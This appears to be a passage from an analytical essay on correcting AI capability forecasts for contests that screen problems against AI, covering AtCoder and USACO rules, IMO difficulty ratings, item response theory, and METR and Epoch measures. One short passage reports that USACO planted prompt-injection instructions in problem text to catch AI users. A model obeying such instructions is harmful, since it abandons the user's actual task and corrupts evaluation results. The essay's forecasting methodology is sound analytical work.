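Rule changes can alter the field as much as cheating does, but they are easier to date. In October 2025, AtCoder extended its ban on generative AI, which already covered its beginner and regular algorithm contests, to its hardest series, the Grand Contests. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) also withdrew permission for AI autocomplete, which the site had allowed that August, and told contestants not to read the AI summaries in search results. Contestants may still use AI to translate the problem statement with a prescribed prompt. The announcement appeals to contestants' integrity, so the ban doesn't guarantee a field without AI.

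AtCoder was more permissive in its heuristic contests, where people could ask AI for ideas and code but couldn't have it improve a solution automatically over many runs. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) notes that some chat services had begun to write, test and improve code by themselves after one ordinary prompt, so a contestant could break the rule without knowing it.

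On August 29, 2026, AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests, apart from translation and a few approved autocomplete tools. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that current systems can do much of the work from the problem statement alone, and that people who pay for expensive plans may get an unfair advantage. A model's percentile in a contest before that date compares it with people who were allowed AI help, while people in later contests mostly weren't. Sakana AI's agent won its four-hour contest under the old rules, so some of the 804 people it beat may have used a chatbot. That possibility makes the win more impressive but less useful for comparing the agent with unaided people.

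AtCoder plans to have a Human Only division and a With AI division for its long heuristic contests, but hasn't said when. If both divisions get the same problem, comparing a model's rank in each would show how much AI has raised the human standard. The comparison would be imperfect because people would choose their own division, and stronger contestants might prefer one over the other.

The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) has split its results in another way. In the 2025–2026 season, American students in the top two divisions could earn a certified score only if they started at noon Eastern time on Saturday, when USACO released the problems. That rule limits the use of leaked solutions, but a student who starts on time at home can still ask a chatbot. USACO therefore added a proctored contest in March 2026, open only to the best American entrants from the online rounds, and chose finalists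 for its training camp mainly by their results in that contest.

The proctored contest gives a better comparison with unaided people, but its contestants are far stronger than those online, so a model at the 50th percentile there might be near the top online. USACO also moved everyone in the online platinum division down to gold at the start of the season. A gold percentile from early 2026 therefore compares a model with stronger people than a gold percentile from 2025 does, whether or not anybody cheated.

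The Falcon reports that USACO has also used prompt injection to catch people who use AI. If the planted instructions are in the problem text, a model given the original page may follow them, leading the evaluator to record a false failure.

### The same ability on two different papers

Even when the field of contestants stays the same, a result depends on the problems. The 2025 IMO paper, for example, was almost useless for detecting progress, though there is no sign that anybody designed it against AI.

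Epoch AI took its difficulty ratings from a scale with steps of five. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) describes a 5 as the easiest problem that belongs at the IMO and a 25 as the lowest level at which members of the strongest teams might struggle. No country should expect its whole team to get full marks on a 40, and fewer than about five students will solve a 50. Chen rated the 2024 problems 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40, and the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50.

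The table shows how many problems a hypothetical system would solve if it could solve every problem up to a given rating and none above it.

| Hardest rating it can solve | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 30 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 35 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 40 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 45 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A system at 25 would have gone from three problems to five, and from 21 points to 35, without improving. In 2025, 35 points was just enough for a gold medal. A system that had risen from 25 to 45 between the two contests would also have scored 35 in 2025, so nobody could have told the two apart from their scores.

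At the 2025 IMO, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the five easier problems, but AI had already solved harder ones. In May 2025, Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the American olympiad. The year before, its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the IMO. The models' failure on the sixth problem, rated 50, ruled out only extremely fast progress. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was in reliability, because the models could submit only one answer per problem and still wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

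A forecaster who bet on AI winning gold in 2025 would have won largely because of which problems were set that year. Before treating a medal as new evidence about AI capability, it helps to check whether the contest had any problems at the difficulty where current models begin to fail.

### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 IMO gave a clearer result. An AFP report in The Standard says that seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, as did the systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu. According to Xiaohongshu, companies received the problems after the students took the exam, had to answer within a time limit without human help, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. The official results are stronger evidence because the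 report doesn't say who graded the solutions from Das's test.

Five students got full marks in 2025 and seven did in 2026, so the paper was not easy for people. A perfect score is also easier to interpret than the previous year's result, because a system that solves every problem has solved the hardest one, however hard it was.

The IMO is not known to screen its problems against AI models, so this score needs no correction for problems chosen because a reference model happened to fail them. The human results come from the same six problems. If there was hidden screening, it would only make full marks more impressive.

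Full marks also hide any differences above that level. The systems tied with the top 1% of contestants, so the contest can't show whether they were slightly or far better than the seven students, or how the systems rank against each other. Future IMOs will reveal little about progress among the best systems, though they can still show whether cheaper models are catching up.

AI solved four problems in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026, but the even steps are partly a coincidence. Google's 2024 system took two to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours, and the 2025 paper had an unusual gap in the middle of its difficulty range.

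### Where human difficulty misleads

The imaginary system in the table solved problems in the order of their ratings, but real systems don't. In 2024, AlphaProof solved the problem rated 40 but failed the one rated 35. In MathArena's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25, but no publicly available model solved Problem 1, which was rated 5.

Problem 1's rating is right for people but badly wrong for the experimental models that solved it. The problem asks about lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes the difference to language models lacking the spatial intuition to see the step.

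Assumptions about what students know can cause an error in the other direction. Chen rates problems for well-trained students and assumes that they don't know specialized theorems that would make a problem trivial. The sixth problem of the 2007 IMO is rated 50 on the assumption that the student has never seen the combinatorial Nullstellensatz theorem. A model trained on much of published mathematics has probably encountered it. Chen also gives higher ratings to problems with long calculations or many cases, where students run out of time or make slips. Some of that work is very easy for a model that can write and run code.

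Chen warns that the ratings are only one expert's opinion. Counting how many people solved each problem avoids relying on that opinion, but contestants get three problems at a time, so a problem's score also depends on the ones before it. At the 2017 IMO, the second problem averaged 2.304 points out of 7 and the third only 0.042, though Chen rates both at 40. The graders were generous on the second problem, which also took students so long that few made a serious attempt at the third. Many of Chen's students solved the third when they got it alone. A model that tackles each problem separately doesn't lose time to earlier ones, so its success on the third would look far more superhuman than it was. Contestants' choices about where to spend their time may also explain why AtCoder's Problem C looked harder for people than D.

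These errors affect the test for anti-AI design that compares a model's success on equally difficult problems from two contests. Suppose one contest sets mostly spatial problems and the other mostly algebra, all rated 15. A model that is weak at spatial reasoning will do worse on the first, and an evaluator who matches only the ratings may conclude that the first contest's organizers screened against AI. The evaluator can remove much of this risk by also matching the problems by subject and using results from people who attempted each problem separately.

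An evaluator can also check whether the ratings work for a particular model by giving it several fresh runs on rated problems newer than its training data. If its success rate falls steadily as the ratings rise, the ratings are a reasonable guide to which problems will be hard for it. If it fails many problems rated 5 and solves many rated 25, its human percentile still describes its result in that contest but is a poor basis for predicting which problems it will solve next.

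## How to correct a forecast for anti-AI design

After checking how testers ran the model and who the human contestants were, a forecaster still has to correct for the choice of problems. The right correction depends on what the forecast is about.

### Decide what is being forecast

Whether to correct for anti-AI screening depends on what is being forecast. Screening distorts contest results as a measure of skill, so its effect should be removed when the question is "Will AI be able to solve most ad hoc programming problems by the end of 2027?" But if the question is "Will an AI win AtCoder's 2027 algorithm final?", the organizers' choice of problems is one of the causes of the result, and a forecaster who removes the effect of screening will be too optimistic about the AI.

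In the earlier example of 100 candidate items, the reference model's 54% on the whole pool is the better forecast of how it would do on problems of that kind, while its 30% on the items that survived screening is better for forecasting a fresh run on the finished test.

A skill forecast also needs a clearly defined pool of problems. "The problems that second-division Codeforces setters would propose if they ignored AI" is specific enough to sample from, at least roughly, but "coding ability" isn't. The most common mistake is to forecast an event when the aim is to learn about a skill. People who ask whether an AI will win a medal mostly want to know how good AI is at mathematics, and they would do better to forecast the medal and the skill separately.

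### Put the rejected items back

If the organizers kept the items they rejected, the correction is a weighted average:

pool score = (share rejected × score on rejected items) + (share kept × score on kept items).

In a fresh run, the reference model would solve about 74% of the 54 rejected items and 30% of the 46 kept ones, so its score on the whole pool would be 0.54 × 74% + 0.46 × 30% ≈ 54%. The same calculation works for any other model run on both groups. If running every item costs too much, a random sample is enough. Running 20 of the 54 rejected items would usually give an estimate within about 10 points of the true pool score.

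The forecaster needs the rejected items and the reason for each rejection. The forecaster should add back only the items that organizers dropped because a model solved them. In Codeforces Round 1000, for example, the organizers would have dropped some problems anyway for reasons unrelated to AI. Five rewrites of one problem should count as one item.

It is also safer to average the AI's scores within each slot and then average across slots, because organizers may try more candidate problems for some slots than for others. If they tried ten candidates for the third slot of a six-slot round and one for each of the others, two-thirds of the pool would be third-slot problems, and a plain average would mostly describe those.

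### Set bounds when the rejected items are missing

Organizers rarely publish rejected items, so a forecaster usually has to work with a range of estimates. Suppose a new model has three times the reference model's odds of solving each item in the example. It would score 48% on the kept items and 69% on the pool, but the forecaster would see only the 48%.

| What the forecaster knows or assumes | Lowest pool score | Highest pool score |
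|---|---|---|
| The organizers rejected 54 of 100 items | 22% | 76% |
| Also, the model does at least as well on rejected items as on kept ones | 48% | 76% |
| Also, it does at least as well on rejected items as the reference model | 62% | 76% |
| The number rejected is unknown, but the model does at least as well on rejected items as on kept ones | 48% | almost 100% |

With no assumptions, the range is as wide as the share of items the organizers rejected, here 54 points, which is too wide to be much use. The third row is far better, and it needs only a count of the rejections and a fresh run of the reference model on the finished test. The reference model solved 54 items the first time, so it should solve about 54 on a second run of the whole pool. About 14 of those would be kept items. The other 40 must come from the 54 rejected items, a solve rate of 74%.

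This shortcut assumes one screening try per item and the same setup in both runs. If the organizers gave the model three tries, the number of rejected items overstates what it can do in one try. Assuming that a new model matches the reference model on the rejected items is fairly safe for a stronger model from the same developer, but riskier for another company's model, which may fail on different items.

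Screening could easily lower a real model's score more than it does in this example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each model six times on every task in a large set. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 averages 50% on the mixed third, it would score 50% overall. After one round of screening, it would score only 11% to 17% on the remaining tasks, depending on how much its success rate varies among the mixed ones.

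Someone who has the text of the rejected items but can't run the model on them may soon be able to predict its results. Entrants in Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* wrote programs that estimate the chance that a given AI system answers a given question correctly, without running the system. The organizers score each program by the average squared error of its probabilities, so a program that always answers 50% gets 0.25. Submissions closed on November 30, 2026, and the organizers are now reviewing them. Such predictions will probably be least reliable for items that setters chose because models are unusually weak at them.

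### Run old and new models on old and new items

For a trend, one year's pool isn't enough. In the earlier example of a contest that organizers adapt every year, the best model scored 27% each time. Running both years' models on both years' items reveals what happened:

| | First year's items | Second year's items |
|---|---|---|
| First year's model | 27% | 12% |
| Second year's model | 50% | 27% |

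The contest produces only the two 27% figures. On the first year's items, the score rose from 27% to 50%. This is a gain of one unit in ability, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, here from 0.37 to 1. The second year's items show the same gain, from 12% to 27%. Comparing the scores within either row shows that the items also became one unit harder, which is why the published score didn't change.

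"One unit" means only this change in odds on these items. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a temperature scale does, so a unit gained this year may not be as large an improvement as a unit gained last year. A forecaster can still use the unit to compare models on the same problems, but should be wary of calling progress steady just because it comes to one unit a year.

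The two columns should agree. Suppose they didn't, because the second year's model had scored 70% on the first year's items instead of 50%. The gain would then be 1.8 units on the old items and 1.0 on the new ones. The old problems may have entered the model's training data, or the organizers may have found a weakness that persists while the model's other skills improve. Testing the model on new problems in the old style that have never been online would help distinguish between these explanations.

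The older model must still be available in the same version and with the same settings, but developers withdraw old models. It should also not be the reference model, because screening lowers that model's score the most. Small contests give imprecise estimates. With 50 items a year, a measured gain of one unit is consistent with a true gain between about 0.2 and 1.8. A single six-problem round is too small to be useful, so it makes sense to combine many rounds.

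### Link several years on one scale

With more than two years of results, the forecaster can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together using item response theory, the body of methods behind the ability and difficulty formula. The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the successes and failures. This method works only if the years overlap, either because some models were run on several years' items or because some items appear in several years. Without overlap, a rise in ability and a fall in difficulty fit the data equally well.

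Zhou and colleagues use a longer formula that also allows for how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty))).

Here *c* is the chance of success by guessing, *d* is the item's feasibility, or ceiling, and *a* is the slope, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ignoring the slope can badly distort a trend. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on its capability scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. If organizers replaced one kind of problem with the other, scores could jump or stall even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

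The shared items also have to be close in difficulty to the models' abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that the hardest items in the benchmarks they studied rarely rated above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. By the simple formula, a model two units above an item already solves it 88% of the time, and another unit raises that only to 95%. Their estimates for single items were also somewhat unstable. When they re-estimated difficulties from random subsets of the items, the new values correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95, so a link between years should use dozens of items rather than three or four.

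Old items are the obvious ones to share, but they are also the most likely to be in the training data, so one precaution is to repeat the test on newer items. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this kind of check for Slay the Spire, a strategy game almost ten years old that models have learned a lot about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs on the original and 35% on the 2026 sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs on the original and 95% on the sequel. In log-odds, the sequel is therefore about 1.2 units easier for people and about 1.0 unit easier for Astra. If Astra's results on the original had depended mostly on prior knowledge of the game, this gap should have been much larger than 0.2 units. A gap this small means little because the human figures are estimates.

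Another precaution is to keep some items private and compare scores on the private and public items. This comparison also needs care, because a model can do better on public tasks for legitimate reasons. METR (2026) reported in March that about 15% of its tasks were public and that excluding them cut Claude Opus 4.6's result by 40%. The drop came from the model's high scores on one group of public research tasks, and METR thought those scores seemed legitimate.

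### Compare with measures that don't depend on the contest

If a contest score stays flat while independent measures of capability rise steeply, the problems have probably become harder for models. Two such measures are widely used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put many models and benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. In September, it had found the best score rising by about 14 points a year. That is a gain of 1.1 units on a test with WeirdML's slope and 2.9 units on one with ARC-AGI's. If a contest has a slope in that range and uses the same skills as the index, a flat yearly score would mean that its problems were getting harder by between one and three units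 a year.

That proviso often fails. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the general index, but 164 and 167 on software engineering. For a programming contest, the software version is the better check. Lee's general score for Astra is also three points lower than the one Mantell and Stewart give, probably because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should give the date.

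METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

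The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's tentative correction for noisy human times lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to the difference between a 20-hour horizon and a 27-hour one.

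Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) re-analyzed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range would have looked faster than it was.

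Both measures come from tasks that somebody chose, so the questions about contest problems also apply to them. METR's established tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR doesn't mention screening them against models when it describes them. The November update added much longer tasks, but this isn't anti-AI design, because they take people longer too. However, tasks with automatic scoring suit AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

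The ECI includes tests that people built to defeat AI, such as ARC-AGI, but these distort it less than they would distort an ordinary average. If every model does poorly on a benchmark, the fitting procedure assigns it a high difficulty and leaves the models' scores nearly unchanged. A benchmark that is especially hard for one developer's models would still lower those models' scores. The forecaster should also check that the contest isn't one of the index's inputs, because if it is, the two measures aren't independent.

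These measures suit contests better than they suit jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found Astra 17 points behind Fable on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. Naam is comparing tidy tasks with messy ones, so this doesn't prove that METR mismeasured anything, but it is a good reason not to use a horizon to forecast work inside a company. A programming contest, with its clear problem statements and hidden tests, is much closer to what METR measures.

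### Allow for the organizers' reaction

Forecasting a named event requires predicting what the organizers will do as well as what the models can do. For example, a contest might start at difficulty 1, while the best model starts at ability 0 and gains one unit a year.

| Organizers' policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
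| Adapt until problems can't get harder for AI without becoming too hard for people | 27% | 27% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Adapt for three years, then give up | 27% | 27% | 27% | 88% | 95% |

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when a model will first score 70%. Without adaptation, the model reaches 70% in year 3. If the organizers adapt until they run out of suitable problems, it gets there in year 5. If they stop adapting after year 3, the score jumps by 61 points in a single year, although the model improved no faster than before. The two adapted contests look the same up to year 3, and a forecaster who extended the line would predict 27% for year 4.

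A better forecast considers separately the case where the organizers keep screening problems against AI and the case where they give up. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that they will give up after year 3 should put the chance of a 70% score in year 4 at about 40%, ignoring luck. Evidence about the organizers then matters as much as evidence about the models. It helps to know whether problem setters complain about the effort, as they did on Codeforces, and whether supervision has removed the reason for screening. The organizers could also ban AI entrants, which could leave the forecast question without an answer.

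The 2022 bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how much a forecast can depend on the choices of a committee that isn't thinking about AI. Christiano was most confident that AI would fail on the hardest IMO problems, but he considered one way he could be wrong. He guessed that each year there was a 2–3% chance that the hardest problem would be a three-variable inequality, a type that is often much easier for machines than for people. The bet covered four olympiads, so the chance of at least one such problem was about 10%. If a serious AI effort had even odds of solving it, this possibility alone gave him a more than 4% chance of being wrong.

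A gold medal depended even more on the committee, because gold takes only four or five solved problems, and one paper that suited AI in four years would be enough. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of suiting AI, the chance of at least one such paper in four would be 34%. Christiano raised his estimate for gold for this reason, but screening would have removed those papers.

Shortly before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI forecast a 70% chance that AlphaProof, Google's specialized system, would win gold if Google released a result. Nearly all of that 70% came from the possibility of an exam without much hard combinatorics, on which AlphaProof could grind out proofs by brute force. Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a general-purpose language model would either find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, normally the two hardest. The committee then set a Problem 3 that was unusually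 easy for its position, and models from OpenAI and Google solved it. The 5% event happened partly because the models were better than expected and partly because Epoch AI had used a problem's position to estimate its difficulty.

### Write resolution criteria that survive a redesign

Resolution criteria are the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. For a skill, they should name a frozen item set and fix the conditions:

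> Will any model on public sale by December 31, 2027 solve at least half of the 60 problems in a named private set, averaged over four fresh runs of each problem? The tester will use the highest effort setting on sale, allow code execution but no web search, and limit each run to six hours. If the set leaks, the tester will use a reserve set that people found equally hard.

"Model" should mean a fixed combination of model version, surrounding software and effort setting. Stanford AIMS follows this rule in its competition and counts the same model run under two programs as two test-takers.

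For an event, the criteria have to cover what the organizers might do:

> Will an AI system outscore every human finalist on the problems of the 2027 final, within the same time limit and without human help? The question resolves according to the organizers' official result. If they admit no AI system, a named tester will run one on the problems within 30 days, without web search. These rules apply whether or not the organizers designed the problems to be hard for AI.

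The named tester allows a question to be resolved even if organizers ban AI. Many questions become void after a ban, but a ban is most likely when an AI would have won, so excluding those cases would make the record understate how often AI would win.

Forecast questions should avoid the phrase "the hardest problem", or at least define it. At the 2024 IMO, Chen rated Problem 3 harder than Problem 6, and AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3. A question about whether AI would solve the hardest problem that year would resolve as no by Chen's ratings, but as yes if "hardest" meant the last problem. A better question names the rating, the person who assigns it and the deadline for assigning it.

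It also helps to add a companion question on whether the organizers will say they dropped problems a model had solved. Forecasters can then give one probability for an adapted contest and another for an ordinary one, and readers can see how much of a disagreement is about AI rather than about what the organizers will do.

### From a reported score to a corrected estimate

In this invented case, a newspaper reports that a new model, N, solved 3 of 12 problems in an online contest, and concludes that AI still fails three-quarters of programming problems.

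1. The forecaster wants to know N's success rate, with one attempt per problem, on the kind of problem that these organizers propose. That is a skill.

2. The organizers' announcement says that they ran an older model, R, once on each of 30 candidates, dropped the 18 it solved and kept the 12 it failed. The adaptation is "documented", but the rejected problems are not available.

3. The forecaster runs both models four times on the 12 problems, with web search off. N solves 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%, and R solves 12 of 48, or 25%. On average, N solves four of the problems and R solves three.

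4. With no further assumptions, N would solve between 4 and 22 of the 30 candidates, or 13% to 73%.

5. R solved 18 candidates in the screening run and should solve about 18 again. Three of those would be among the kept problems, so R must solve about 15 of the 18 rejected ones. If N does at least as well on them, it solves between 15 + 4 = 19 and 18 + 4 = 22 of the 30, or 63% to 73%. The middle of that range is 68%.

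6. Thirty problems are a small sample of what the organizers might propose. Allowing for chance widens the range to about 45% to 86%.

7. R solves 60% of the candidates and N about 68%, a gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 units before allowing for chance. N came out four months after R, and four months of the usual rise in the ECI would be worth 0.4 to 1.0 units, depending on the slope. The two ranges overlap, so the check raises no alarm.

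The corrected estimate is about 68%, with a range of 45% to 86%, so the reported 25% is well below the range. Most of the correction comes from step 5, and it would be much smaller if the organizers had tried R several times on each problem or if N were weak where R is strong.

The forecast for the next contest depends on whether the organizers again screen problems with the newest model. A reasonable guess for the reported score is around 30% if they do, while 70% is more likely if they stop. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to more screening should report both possibilities, because the weighted average of 42% is unlikely in either case.

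All these steps raised the estimate. Others would lower it:

- Developers may publicize only their successes. Epoch AI suspected that Google would release AlphaProof's 2025 result only if it was impressive. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites evidence that selective reporting by companies distorted a popular chatbot leaderboard. A system with a 30% chance of a medal in any one contest has a 76% chance of at least one medal in four, so the forecaster should ask for the results of every contest it entered.

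- Some rejected problems would never have made the final set, because they were too easy, too familiar or simply dull. Putting them back makes N look better than it would on a normal contest from before AI.

- The problems and their solutions may have been online before the forecaster's runs. Switching off web search doesn't help if N's training data include them.

- The forecaster may have given N more time or money than anyone would in practice. An estimate for ordinary users needs a run at the settings they use.

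- Contest problems have clear statements and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. An estimate of 68% on contest problems should come down before anyone applies it to a programmer's job, and the contest gives no way of knowing by how much.
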